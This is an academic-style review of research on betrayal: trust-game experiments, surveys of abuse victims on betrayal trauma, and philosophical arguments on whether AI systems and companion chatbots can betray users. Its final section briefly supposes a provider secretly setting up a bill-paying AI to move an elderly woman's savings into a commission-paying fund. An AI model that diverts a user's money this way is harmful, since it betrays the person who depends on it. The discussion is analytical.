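An airbag has no obligations and does not know that anyone trusts it, so it cannot betray trust as the carer in case B does. Some buyers may have felt that the manufacturer would be betraying them. Others may have hated the idea of dying from something they had bought for protection, which would mean that people can react as they do to betrayal even when nobody has betrayed them. Researchers have since looked for this aversion in people's dealings with algorithms.

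*Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports five follow-up studies on the role of emotion. People became more willing to choose the safer product when the harm came from an omission rather than an action, or when the researchers added positive imagery or presented the risks visually. People also chose the safer product more often for someone else than for themselves. The fifth study examined the role of an intuitive thinking style.

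### A stranger or a lottery

Choices between imaginary cars have no real consequences for participants, so economists have measured betrayal aversion with real money. In the United States, Bohnet and Zeckhauser developed the best-known experiment, reported in *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004). Bohnet and colleagues later extended it to Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. In all, 833 people took part, including 145 from the earlier study, and the new participants were all university students.

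In the trust game, one player, the investor, chose between a sure 10 points and a gamble on an anonymous second player, the trustee. If she took the sure option, the trustee also got 10. If she gambled, the trustee could either give each of them 15 points or take 22 and leave her 8. A point was worth a dollar in the United States and a similar amount, relative to student wages, in the other countries.

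Other investors faced the same choice with a lottery in place of the trustee's decision. The second player still received 15 or 22 points but made no decision. Both players' payoffs matched those in the trust game, so any difference in the investors' behaviour should be due to whether a person or chance decided the outcome. A third group faced the lottery without a second player, which let the researchers check whether investors cared about someone else's winnings.

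The researchers asked each investor for the lowest probability of getting 15 points at which she would gamble, and then compared her answer with the actual probability. In the trust game, the actual probability was the share of trustees in the session who had chosen to split the money evenly. If her answer was no higher than the actual probability, she took the gamble, and otherwise she got the sure 10 points. Investors had no reason to exaggerate, because someone who would accept a 40 percent chance but wrote 60 would miss gambles she wanted to take.

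An investor who cared only about her own average winnings would accept the gamble at the probability *p* for which

15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10,

which gives *p* = 2/7, or about 29 percent. Investors in every country demanded more than this on average, even from the lottery.

| Country | Average probability demanded from a person | From a lottery that also paid a second player | From a lottery with no second player | Trustees who split the money evenly |
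|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 51% | 43% | 47% | 35% |
| China | 58% | 49% | 40% | 29% |
| Oman | 72% | 47% | 59% | 32% |
| Switzerland | 51% | 40% | 48% | 28% |
| Turkey | 49% | 33% | 40% | 46% |
| United States | 54% | 32% | 37% | 29% |
| All six | 55% | 40% | 45% | – |

Across the six countries, investors wanted a chance of success 15 percentage points higher to trust a person than to enter an otherwise identical lottery. The gap was positive in every country but statistically significant only in Oman, the United States, Turkey and Switzerland, and the Swiss result was borderline in one of the two tests.

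Bohnet and colleagues also give a formula that shows how much investors seem to dislike betrayal. Let the 15-point outcome be worth 1 to the investor, losing the lottery 0, and the sure 10 points *s*. She accepts the lottery when its chance of success reaches *s*. If a betrayal is worse for her than losing the lottery by an amount *b*, she accepts the trust game only at a probability *p* for which

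*p* − (1 − *p*)*b* = *s*, so that *p* = (*s* + *b*)/(1 + *b*).

With the averages *s* = 0.40 and *p* = 0.55, *b* = 1/3. A betrayal was therefore about a third worse than the loss alone, measuring the loss as the difference in value between winning and losing the lottery. This estimate is rough because different people played the two games.

American investors gave up almost nothing on average by refusing to trust. Only 29 percent of American trustees split the money evenly, so an investor who trusted a random one would earn almost exactly 10 points on average, the same as the sure option. In Turkey, 46 percent of trustees split it evenly, so an investor who refused to trust gave up about 1.2 points on average.

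But a trustee who keeps 22 points probably hasn't betrayed anyone in the philosophers' sense. The instructions used neutral language, and he promised nothing. He resembles Sara before she promised to feed Andy's mice, so O'Neil would say that the investor's trust had no existing obligation to reinforce, unless the trustee already had a duty to share the money fairly. The game measures how people feel about depending on a stranger's decency, which is close to trust. But we can learn little from it about carers, who accept a duty before they break it.

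### Not wanting to find out

Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, investigated what investors want to avoid. In their game, an investor could split $10 evenly with a trustee or trust him with all of it. If she trusted him, the $10 became $30, and he could either split it evenly or keep $28 and leave her $2.

In the ordinary version, 65.4 percent of investors trusted. In another version, a computer paid each investor according to a random draw from all the trustees' decisions. The odds were the same, and investors could still end up with $2, but they would not learn what their own trustees had done. In this version, 92.0 percent trusted. The possibility of learning of a personal betrayal thus reduced the share of investors who trusted by 26.6 percentage points. When investors could choose between the two arrangements or refuse to trust, all of them chose one of the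 two arrangements.

Aimone and Houser's experiment removes one rival explanation for Bohnet's results, because its investors faced the same group of trustees in each version. Some of Bohnet's investors might have demanded better odds from people than from lotteries only because they expected the two to succeed at different rates.

It is still unclear what the investors disliked, because the random draw changed two things. It kept them from learning what their own trustees had done, and it meant that those trustees no longer decided how much they won. Aimone and Houser acknowledge that earlier studies had not separated aversion to being betrayed from aversion to knowing about it. The distinction matters for the woman whose carer secretly borrows $20,000 and puts it back. If people dislike only the discovery, the experiments explain why betrayal hurts but don't support the idea that an undiscovered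 betrayal wrongs anyone.

Trustees behaved differently too: 66.3 percent kept the $28 when they did not know about the random draw, and 85.3 percent kept it when everyone knew that investors would never learn what their own trustees had done. In the second case, an investor who trusted could expect an average of only $3.91, less than the $5 she could have had by refusing, and just 58.8 percent of investors trusted. Aimone and Houser conclude that some trustees choose not to keep the money because they expect betrayal to hurt the investor.

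Hiding betrayals can therefore make people more trusting while giving them less reason to trust. Aimone and Houser (2013), in *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion*, suggest that successful institutions may avoid this problem by letting people choose not to learn whether they were betrayed. A trustee who cannot be sure the investor will look away still has a reason to be honest. This arrangement would work poorly for the woman in case B because she already leaves her bank statements unopened.

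### How many people are averse to betrayal

Group averages can hide large differences between people. Aimone and colleagues therefore had the same 56 students play both the trust game and the lottery, with the same payoffs as in Bohnet's experiment. On average, the students required at least a 53.5 percent chance of a good outcome to trust a person and 49.4 percent to play the lottery, a gap of only 4.1 points.

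Of the 56 participants, 44.6 percent demanded better odds from a person than from the lottery, 32.1 percent demanded better odds from the lottery, and the rest treated the two alike. On average, the first group wanted odds 24.0 points better to trust a person, and the second would have accepted odds 20.6 points worse.

These figures are weak evidence that people are averse to betrayal on average. The overall gap of 4.1 points would have a standard error of about 2.6 even if everyone in each group had exactly that group's average gap, so chance could easily have produced it. The split of 25 people against 18 is also inconclusive, since coin tosses would often produce one as uneven.

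The gap may have been smaller than Bohnet's for several reasons. Aimone and colleagues set the odds in both games from the same pool of trustees and told the students so, which should have kept the students from approaching the two games with different expectations. The students had also played a similar game before, and Aimone and colleagues suspect this made them less apprehensive about betrayal. Finally, people who answer the same question twice may try to be consistent.

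The individual measure seems to capture something other than ordinary caution. A student's choice among lotteries predicted how good a chance she demanded from the lottery in the experiment, but not whether she was averse to betrayal. In follow-up sessions with 71 people, the researchers subtracted 25 from every payoff so that all outcomes were losses. Betrayal aversion did not differ significantly between the two versions, and people who showed more of it in one tended to show more in the other.

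### Trusting people against the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found almost the opposite of what Bohnet and colleagues had. American students received $5, which they could keep or hand to an anonymous trustee. If handed over, the money grew to $20, and the trustee could return $10 or keep everything. Each student also decided whether to bet $5 on drawing a white ball from an urn, with the same odds and the same prize.

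When the odds of success were 80 percent, 70.0 percent of the students trusted and 77.5 percent took the bet, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the odds were 46 percent, 28.6 percent took the bet, but 54.3 percent trusted the stranger. Trusting at these odds paid $4.60 on average, so most students gave up a sure $5 for a gamble worth less.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning think people dislike betrayal but dislike showing distrust even more. An investor who names the odds at which she would trust somebody is still deciding whether to get involved, whereas one who already has a partner must either trust that person or openly refuse. In another of their experiments, more than 60 percent of investors handed over the money when they already had a partner, but only about 35 percent did when they would get a partner only if they handed it over.

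Investors may also have trusted out of guilt, because in this experiment a trustee got nothing if the investor refused to trust him, whereas in Bohnet's they each got 10 points. Fetchenhauer and Dunning answer with data from a study by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, who asked people to choose between a sure payment and a 50–50 bet. In that study, 46 percent gambled when the sure payment would leave another person with nothing, and 48 percent gambled when it would leave both people with the same amount. Guilt therefore seems unlikely to explain why so many students trusted at poor odds.

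The reluctance to show distrust fits O'Neil's idea that trust honours the person who receives it, since refusing to trust someone would then withhold that honour. It also suggests that people sometimes trust for reasons other than expecting honesty. A lonely woman might keep giving her carer the bank card because asking for it back would be an accusation. Both the carer and an observer could easily mistake her politeness for confidence.

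Together, these experiments make it likely that people treat the risk of betrayal differently from an equal risk from chance, but they do not show that people always avoid the risk of betrayal. The result depends on whether researchers ask people for the minimum odds they would accept or for a direct decision, and on whether the investor already has a partner. Fetchenhauer and Dunning note that a 2007 study by Hong and Bohnet only partly replicated the earlier American result.

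### Whether the reaction is a mistake

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that people often make moral judgements with rules of thumb, which usually work well but sometimes produce errors. "Avoid anyone who might betray you" would be such a rule. He thinks people are mistaken to apply it to airbags, because doing so increases their risk of the death they wanted to avoid. In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005), he claims that we can identify such errors without first agreeing on a contentious moral theory.

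Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal Aversion Is Reasonable*, accept that people use moral rules of thumb, but suggest that it may be reasonable to avoid a product that could betray them. One defense is that the added risk to a single buyer is small. If a driver has a 1 percent chance of a serious crash while she owns the car, choosing the more dangerous airbag raises her chance of death by about 1 in 10,000. She might sensibly accept that extra risk for peace of mind if the safer airbag would frighten her every time she drove.

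The same defence works badly for a regulator. If a million drivers face this choice, about 10,000 will have a serious crash, and 99 more of them will die with the more dangerous airbag than with the safer one. A regulator who banned the safer airbag to spare people the thought of betrayal would be making a serious mistake. Koehler and Gershoff found that people more often pick the safer product when choosing for others, which suggests that many participants would agree. Their choices for themselves may still have been reasonable, since a person can accept a risk for her own peace of mind that she would not impose on someone else.

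Buyers may also have reasons to distrust the stated odds. In real life, a report that an airbag has killed someone often means that the manufacturer was careless, and there may be other faults that nobody has found. The experimenters specified the risks exactly, but people may still have followed a habit that works well when they know less. Sunstein could accept this explanation, because he is describing rules that work in ordinary life but fail in unusual cases.

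Sunstein is probably right about the airbags if the only aim is to survive, but this does not make it a mistake to judge the carer in case B more harshly than the online thief. The carer has a duty not to steal and knows that her client trusts her, and a harsher judgement might discourage other carers from stealing, none of which applies to an airbag. However, the airbag study weakens one argument for treating betrayal as an additional wrong. If people react in much the same way to a device that cannot wrong anyone, the strength of their reaction is poor evidence of a further wrong.

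### Varying trust and vulnerability separately

None of these experiments varied both the victim's trust and the victim's vulnerability, so they cannot show whether people judge betrayal worse because the victim is vulnerable. The nearest evidence comes from Bohnet and colleagues, who asked students to rate their family's wealth on a six-point scale and found that poorer students did not demand significantly better odds than wealthier ones. But the students were risking a few dollars, and none of them depended on the trustee for care.

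A better test would use four versions of one story, in which the same carer steals the same $20,000. The client would be either frail or healthy, and would either trust the carer or not. Each participant would read one version and rate how wrong the theft was. The ratings would show whether the effect of trust on people's judgments depends on how frail the client is.

Such an interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference. If 100 people read each version and their scores, out of ten, have a standard deviation of two points, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of 0.4 points. The researchers could probably detect an interaction of one point or more but could easily miss one of half a point. They should also ask participants how much they think each client suffered and how likely the carer was to steal again, in case these assumptions affect the scores.

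A fifth version could describe a client with advanced dementia who no longer knows that she has a carer, and so cannot trust her. If participants judged stealing from this client to be at least as bad as stealing from the frail client who trusts her carer, the victim's trust could hardly be the main reason for their judgement.

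## Surveys of victims: whether betrayal does more damage

Experiments with imaginary cars and small sums of money can show how people react to the risk of betrayal, but researchers have to survey victims to learn how much damage a real betrayal does. Most of this research concerns sexual abuse, so it applies only indirectly to stolen savings, but it includes many people who depended on the person who harmed them.

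### Betrayal trauma theory

The psychologist Jennifer Freyd developed betrayal trauma theory in the 1990s, partly to explain why some victims of abuse seem not to notice or remember it. An adult who finds out that a friend is cheating her can confront him or stop seeing him. A young child whose father abuses her can do neither, because she needs him to feed and protect her. If she fully realised what he was doing, she might withdraw from him or accuse him, and he might then look after her less well, so she has a reason not to notice.

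Freyd calls this betrayal blindness. In *Dangerous Safe Havens*, Smith and Freyd (2013) say it ranges from having no memory of the abuse to habitually overlooking signs of a partner's infidelity. They accept that it usually harms the victim, since someone who does not notice abuse can do little to prevent more of it, but they think the need to keep the relationship takes precedence. The abuse still has effects such as anxiety, physical pain and dissociation (a feeling of detachment from one's thoughts, memories or surroundings).

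*Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health* states the theory's two predictions. Abuse by someone close and trusted should be less available to memory than abuse by a stranger, and it should do more psychological and physical damage.

Despite its name, the theory relies on dependence at least as much as on trust. A child who fears her father and expects him to hurt her still needs him. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect extra damage in case C, where the client distrusts her carer but has no other help. It gives less reason to expect extra damage in case D, because the employer can dismiss his bookkeeper as soon as he becomes suspicious.

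### Close and distant perpetrators

Studies of child sexual abuse fit the prediction that betrayal does more damage. In pooled results, post-traumatic stress scores average 1.68 standard deviations higher among victims abused by a relative than among people with no history of child sexual abuse. For victims abused by someone outside the family, the difference is 1.24, and both effects are very large.

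Chance could plausibly have produced that gap, because it comes from only nine samples of the first kind and eight of the second, and results vary widely between samples. Treating each sample as a single observation gives the gap a standard error of roughly 0.26. The figures for both kinds are also well above the average of 0.93 for all studies of child sexual abuse, which suggests that the few studies that separate relatives from other abusers involve victims who were unusually badly affected.

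Research on sexual assault more generally has found something close to the opposite. *Sexual assault victimization and psychopathology* (Dworkin, Menon and colleagues, 2017) combined 497 effect sizes and found more psychological damage in samples with more assaults by strangers. But it found the same in samples with more weapon use and more physical injuries, and strangers may be more likely to use weapons. Dworkin described the finding cautiously, telling the Illinois News Bureau that assault by a stranger or with a weapon "appears to be associated with more risk". The analysis also compared whole samples, so it cannot show that the women assaulted by strangers were the ones with the worst symptoms.

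*Exploring the relationships between sexual violence, mental health and perpetrator identity*, an Australian study of women in primary care, compared individual women according to who had assaulted them. Women assaulted by partners scored 8.0 points higher for post-traumatic stress than women assaulted by strangers, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. The study was small, with 30 women assaulted by partners and 21 by strangers, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 15.2 points. Women assaulted by someone else they knew scored in between.

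These results are easier to reconcile if dependence matters more than acquaintance. A child cannot leave her parents, and many women cannot easily leave a partner, but a woman may know her attacker without needing him for anything. Studies that put every known attacker into one group would then hide most of the effect. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and testing it would require measuring how much each victim depended on the perpetrator.

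### What else differs when the abuser is close

Few studies measure betrayal directly. *The Role of Cumulative Trauma, Betrayal, and Appraisals in Understanding Trauma Symptomatology*, by Martin, Cromer and colleagues, is typical in measuring it by how close the victim was to the perpetrator. By that measure, a woman who had distrusted her violent husband for years would count as highly betrayed, though O'Neil would say he had not betrayed her trust at all.

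The comparison group can also be a problem. *Betrayal Trauma and Gender Differences in Posttraumatic Stress* surveyed 1,041 students and 199 other people and confirmed that traumas high in betrayal were more strongly associated with post-traumatic stress. But its examples of traumas low in betrayal include natural disasters as well as abuse by someone who was not close. If a violent father does more psychological damage than a flood, the reason may be his intent to hurt someone, which a violent stranger shares, rather than the betrayal.

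Even when both groups were harmed by people, abuse by someone close differs in other ways besides betrayal. Abuse within a family tends to start earlier, last longer and be more severe than abuse by a stranger, since a relative can return to the victim for years. It also often breaks up the family when it comes to light. To isolate the effect of betrayal, researchers would have to compare victims whose abuse was equally long and severe, and there may be few of them.

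Other people's reactions may add to the damage. Persson and Dhingra (2020), in *Attributions of Blame in Stranger and Acquaintance Rape*, combined 47 studies and found that people blame a rape victim more if she knew the rapist. Victims who get negative reactions when they tell someone also tend to have more symptoms. Some of the damage that researchers attribute to betrayal could therefore come from friends and police officers who blame the victim.

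Finally, nearly all these studies ask people about long-past events and present symptoms in the same questionnaire. Someone who is depressed may remember more bad events, or remember a relationship as closer or colder than it was. *Betrayal trauma and adult mental health* (Jańczak, Gagliardini and colleagues, 2026), a recent study of this kind, acknowledges that researchers still do not understand well how betrayal trauma leads to later illness.

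### The dispute about forgetting

Freyd's claim about memory is more controversial than her claim about damage. The psychologist Richard McNally criticised the theory in 2007, and Freyd and two colleagues replied the same year. The claim about memory is difficult to test because several different things can look like amnesia. A woman who says that she did not remember the abuse for ten years may have been unable to recall it, may have avoided thinking about it, or may have remembered the events but not understood until she was older that they were abuse. Only the first is amnesia, and researchers can hardly distinguish the three with a questionnaire.

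The milder forms of betrayal blindness are much easier to believe. A client who needs her carer might well accept a poor explanation for missing money because she cannot face looking for somebody else. This requires no special memory mechanism, and it resembles Mackenzie's point that people who trust someone tend to overlook evidence against that person.

The claim that abuse by a close person does more damage doesn't depend on victims forgetting any of it. But if Freyd is right about forgetting, surveys have a further weakness, because the victims with the strongest reason not to notice the abuse would be the least likely to report it.

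### When an organisation fails its members

In *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage*, Freyd defines institutional betrayal as wrongdoing by an institution towards people who depend on it. This includes failing to prevent wrongs that individuals commit within the institution and failing to support the victims afterwards. One example is a university discouraging a student from reporting a rape.

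Smith and Freyd surveyed 345 female students at an American university, with an average age of just under 20. Of these, 233 reported at least one unwanted sexual experience. The researchers asked whether an institution had played a role in any of seven ways, and 46 percent of the 233 women said one had. The most common complaint, from 21.5 percent, was that the institution had made such experiences seem like no big deal. Nine percent said it had made the experience difficult to report, and 2.1 percent said it had punished them. Most of the women who named an institution chose the university or a part of it, such as a residence hall.

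Women who reported institutional betrayal had somewhat worse symptoms, but the effect was small. According to the paper's summary, statistical models accounted for 10 to 17 percent of the variation in each of four kinds of symptom (R² of 0.10 to 0.17), but these models also included the number of unwanted sexual experiences. That number alone had a correlation of 0.38 with sexual symptoms typical of trauma, so it accounted for about 14 percent (0.38²) of the variation in them. The full model accounted for 17 percent, so institutional betrayal added only two or three percentage points.

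Smith and Freyd predicted that institutional betrayal would make the effects of sexual assault worse. They report a significant interaction between betrayal and assault for all four kinds of symptom, but their table marks it as significant only for anxiety and the trauma-specific sexual symptoms. Institutional betrayal did not independently predict any of the symptoms.

Institutional betrayal was about equally common among women who had experienced coercion (47 percent) and those who had not (45 percent), which suggests that women were not simply blaming the university more after worse assaults. Smith and Freyd also cite studies of American veterans and of people who grew up in institutional care, in which abuse within the institution predicted later distress even after accounting for other abuse. Freyd has since written for CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, that institutional betrayal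 is linked to health problems even among people who have suffered similar levels of betrayal by individuals.

The questionnaire measures institutional failure, which is not always a betrayal of trust. A student who had never expected anything of her university could still have answered yes to all seven questions. Some failures, such as not taking steps to prevent assaults, might also be due to incompetence rather than betrayal.

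### Betrayals that people remember

Lalot (2023), in *The unkindest cut of all*, studied more ordinary betrayals. She asked 949 people in four samples, mostly from Britain, France and Switzerland, to describe a time someone had betrayed them, whichever came to mind first. The most common story, at 17 percent, was of an unfaithful partner. Others described friends who revealed secrets or disappeared without explanation. One man had agreed with a colleague that neither would apply for a promotion, but she applied and got it.

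Participants rated how hurt and angry they had felt, whether they had cut ties with the person and whether they had forgiven them, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| Who betrayed them | Share of stories | Hurt | Anger | Cut ties | Forgave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 30% | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Very close friend | 27% | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Friend or acquaintance | 17% | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
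| Family member | 13% | 5.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Someone at work | 13% | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

People were more hurt when they had been closer to the person who betrayed them (correlation 0.33), but they were no angrier (0.03). If anger is a response to having been wronged, they felt about as wronged by a colleague as by a husband. That counts against Margalit's suggestion that only close relationships can be betrayed, although how people use the word "betrayal" cannot settle the question.

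The figures for cutting ties are relevant to Freyd's theory. People were less likely to cut ties with relatives than with friends, although relatives had hurt them more than ordinary friends had. Perhaps they needed their families too much to leave them. But relatives are also hard to avoid at family events, and Lalot did not ask how much anyone depended on the person who had betrayed them.

Her participants used the word "betrayal" broadly, partly because she told them that it could include disappointing someone's hopes. Of their stories, 21 percent were of that kind. In one, a man's friend agreed to go to the cinema with him but turned out to have seen the film already. Most philosophers would say that the friend had only let him down. The study also cannot show whether people would have suffered less from the same loss without a betrayal, because every participant described one.

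### Distrust of similar people and organisations

Betrayal can also harm people who had nothing to do with it. *Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Hsu and Myung, 2022) reports six studies in which people who had recently seen a betrayal were less willing to trust a new person from the betrayer's group. The effect appeared in economic games, where the shared group could be just a label, and in decisions about donating real money to charity. It did not extend to people or organisations outside the group.

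Other research suggests that such effects are common. *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that a team including Emma Levine and Jane Risen ran 21 studies with nearly 12,000 people on how one experience of trusting somebody affects the next. For example, a customer who gets wrong information from one service representative may hold it against the next one.

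A frail woman who turns away every carer from an agency because one of them robbed her may lose care as well as money. Similarly, *Development, Reliability, and Initial Validation of the Fear of Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire* suggests that students who expect their university to treat them badly may not report an assault or ask for help.

Some of this distrust is reasonable. If one carer from an agency turns out to be a thief, the agency may be bad at checking references, so a sensible client would be warier of the next carer. In Chou and colleagues' games, a label alone was hardly evidence of dishonesty, so their participants seem to have overreacted. But Chou and colleagues attribute the effect to violated expectations. People can have expectations of a machine or a bus company without trusting it in the philosophers' sense, so an honest failure might spread distrust too.

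### Greater damage, but not a separate wrong

The surveys moderately support the claim that harm from someone the victim depends on does more damage than similar harm from a stranger. The evidence is strongest for children abused by relatives and weaker for adults, for whom some evidence suggests the opposite. It is also unclear how much of the extra damage comes from betrayal and how much from longer abuse, the loss of a family or being blamed by others. Nobody in these studies was in quite the same position as the woman in case B, though she too depended on the person who harmed her.

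The severity of someone's symptoms is a poor guide to how badly another person treated her, so these surveys do not show that betrayal is a separate wrong, and better surveys would not show it either. About a third of the victims in studies of child sexual abuse have post-traumatic stress disorder, but nobody would conclude that the abusers of the other two thirds did much less wrong. People can also suffer badly when nobody has wronged them, as a widow does, and perhaps as some people do when a company withdraws a chatbot they had become attached to.

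Some victims may be hurt because they recognise a separate wrong in betrayal, and their pain would then be evidence for that wrong. But Kirton's theory of attachment predicts the same pain without any additional wrong, and Lalot's finding that hurt increases with closeness while anger does not fits his theory at least as well.

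## Whether an AI system can betray, in argument and experiment

Suppose the woman in case B dismisses her carer and uses an AI system to pay her bills. It reminds her when the gas bill is due and asks after her grandchildren by name. One month it sends $20,000 to the wrong account, and she never gets the money back. She might well say "But I trusted you," though it is unclear whom she would be accusing.

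Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT compose replies to whatever a person types or says. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, are designed for a continuing personal relationship with the user. They usually have a name, a personality and a record of earlier conversations. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72 percent said they had used AI companions and one in three said they had chosen one over a real person for serious conversations. People also confide in general-purpose systems that were not designed for companionship.

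### Reliance without trust

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he thinks that predicting what another party will do counts only as reliance, and that trust also requires the party to act from goodwill or from a commitment to do what it ought to do. He argues that an AI system has no goodwill because nothing matters to it, so it cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. He also argues that it cannot have the right kind of commitment, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.

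One of Ryan's examples comes from Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. His wife needs to get to hospital, but the robot will not drive through a red light or let him take the wheel. Tavani feels let down, but he admits it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, because its software left it no alternative.

Ryan wrote about systems built for limited tasks and described any emotional reactions they display as programmed in advance. That description fits recent chatbots badly, since their designers do not write the replies and often cannot predict them. But his argument does not depend on that description, because a system can surprise its designers and still have no stake in what happens to anyone.

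O'Neil's account leads to the same conclusion. An AI system can store the sentence "I trust you", but it is doubtful that the system knows this in the way the carer in case B does, and more doubtful that it owes the woman anything.

### Whether having a function is enough

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that trustworthiness does not require goodwill. They define it as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and think AI systems have obligations because they have functions. A heart ought to pump blood because that is its function, and a satnav ought to find an accurate route. *Beyond the algorithm*, a later paper on their theory, explains that functions can come from the designer's intentions or from a history of successful performance. An app designed as a game might therefore acquire the function of comforting lonely people.

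Kelp and Simion use an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley to argue that an AI system might be able to betray someone. A man brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His coworkers may predict that he will do so tomorrow, but they are not entitled to feel betrayed if he does not, because he has no duty to feed them. If betrayal requires failing to do what one ought to do, rather than what others predict, an AI system that fails to perform its function seems to meet that requirement.

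But a function is not an obligation to anybody. A heart that stops has failed to do what it should, but the patient has no complaint against it. The woman with the missing $20,000 is in a similar position if all she can say is that her system malfunctioned.

A system can also perform its function well and still harm the people who use it. Another philosopher, J. Adam Carter, objects that YouTube's recommendation system might be very good at keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories. Their answer is consistent, but it implies that a chatbot built to keep lonely people talking would be trustworthy at that even if it made them lonelier, when its users presumably trust it to do something else.

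Kelp and Simion also point out that people say they trust their cars, so anyone who claims that nobody can trust a car has to explain why so many people are mistaken. But people also say that their cars hate cold mornings, so these remarks may not be literal. A more practical argument is that AI systems now diagnose some cancers better than doctors do, and patients may refuse to rely on systems they do not trust. This is a good reason to want patients to have confidence in accurate systems, but it does not show that the systems could betray them.

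Other philosophers explain trust as reliance on someone to honour a commitment. A friend who says "I'll always be here for you" takes on a commitment. Lange argues that when a companion chatbot produces the same sentence, nobody in the conversation has committed themselves to anything, and calls this "normative hollowing". If anyone has made a commitment, it is the company that runs the system and can change or withdraw it.

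### Trusting the people behind the system

Ryan agrees that somebody is to blame. He says that people who buy things on eBay rely on its website but trust the company and its staff. If an AI system there harms a customer, he holds that any breach of trust is the developers' or users'. Fei Song, whose view Kelp and Simion discuss, thinks people can trust the whole network around an AI system if the people in it are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, similarly hold that people trust a combination of institutions, professionals and ways of holding them to account, rather than an AI system alone.

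This also helps explain much ordinary speech. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of an AI tool for use during childbirth, suggests that calling a technology trustworthy can indirectly express confidence in the people who make and run it. A woman in labour who says she trusts the tool may mean that she trusts the hospital not to use a bad one.

If the $20,000 payment went astray because of an honest mistake in the software, the provider let the woman down without betraying her. But suppose the provider had secretly set up the system to move her savings into a fund that paid the provider commission. If the provider knew she trusted it to handle her money honestly, it betrayed her much as the carer did, and the AI system was only the means it used.

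Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well, so good intentions and reliable machines do not guarantee that people should trust it. They are right, but this does not affect who is to blame for a betrayal. A greater difficulty is that a user may have no opinion of the provider. Someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot every night for a year may not know which company runs it.

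### Lange's argument about who controls the relationship

Lange starts from this difficulty. Companion chatbots appear to involve two parties, but he points out that there are three, since the provider decides how the system behaves. He proposes three conditions that a relationship must meet to support the norms of friendship and other personal relationships:

- Independence: what each party contributes comes from that party and not from an outsider's specifications.
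- No outside control: no outsider can decide or change at will how either party behaves towards the other.
- No substitution: no outsider can replace or remake one of the parties while the relationship appears to continue.

Friends meet all three conditions. Their upbringing and employers influence them, but nobody else can rewrite their personalities. Companion chatbots meet none of them, because the provider can determine how the chatbot responds, alter it without resistance and end it. Updates to Replika and ChatGPT have changed how these chatbots talked to people during ongoing conversations.

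This matters most when the user confides something. If she tells a friend that she is depressed, the friend can see her distress, has probably confided in her too, and has to face her if he tells other people. If she tells a chatbot, its provider decides how it responds and may have access to what she said, but she cannot confront the provider by talking to the chatbot. Lange calls this "displaced vulnerability", meaning that the party with power over what she has revealed does not answer to her within the conversation.

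Lange compares it to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane's love. Roxane cannot hold Cyrano to those words because she is speaking to Christian. Lange thinks telling her about the arrangement would not help enough, since she would still be speaking to the wrong man.

Lange thinks it is wrong to encourage people to expect the commitment and loyalty of a personal relationship while keeping a degree of control that is incompatible with one. Such control is not always wrong in itself, since novelists have it over their characters. He imagines a financial firm whose adviser wins a client's confidence over many months by following the firm's scripts. The firm has obligations to the client because it designed those scripts to make her rely on the adviser, and a disclaimer in the contract does not remove those obligations. He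 thinks providers of companion chatbots have similar obligations, although other considerations can outweigh them.

### A therapist employed by a clinic

Outsiders have some control over many good relationships, so Lange's conditions might seem to condemn too much. In his example, parents who employ a nanny can ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire somebody else.

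A therapist employed by a clinic is a closer parallel to a companion chatbot. The clinic sets her hours, may tell her which treatment to use and can dismiss her, but it can't make her warm one day and cold the next. If the manager tells her to sell patients vitamin pills, she can refuse or warn the patients. When she leaves, her patients know that the next therapist is someone new. So Lange's conditions give the right result here.

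They also apply to a more unusual case. Suppose the clinic offers therapy by text message, and six counsellors take turns writing as "Anna", following a script and reading each other's notes. A patient who had confided in Anna for a year and then found out would have reason to feel cheated.

| Condition | Therapist at a clinic | Six counsellors writing as "Anna" | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
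| Independence | Met | Partly met, since they follow a script | Not met |
| No outside control | Met | Partly met, since each can refuse an instruction | Not met |
| No substitution | Met | Not met | Not met |

The therapist's notes are harder for Lange to explain. The clinic keeps them in its records and decides who can read them. If it changes its policy, the patient can complain to her therapist, but the therapist may have no power over it. So ordinary therapy also puts some of the patient's secrets under the control of someone outside the conversation. Most of her protection also comes from outside it, from the law, professional rules and the clinic's complaints procedure.

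This suggests that if the party with power has to answer to the user somewhere, it matters less than Lange thinks whether it does so within the conversation. He accepts that outside constraints can make up for part of what is missing. A provider could also let users complain to its staff through the chat and require the staff to reply. The provider would still have far more control over its AI system than the clinic has over its therapist, but the user would no longer be in Roxane's position.

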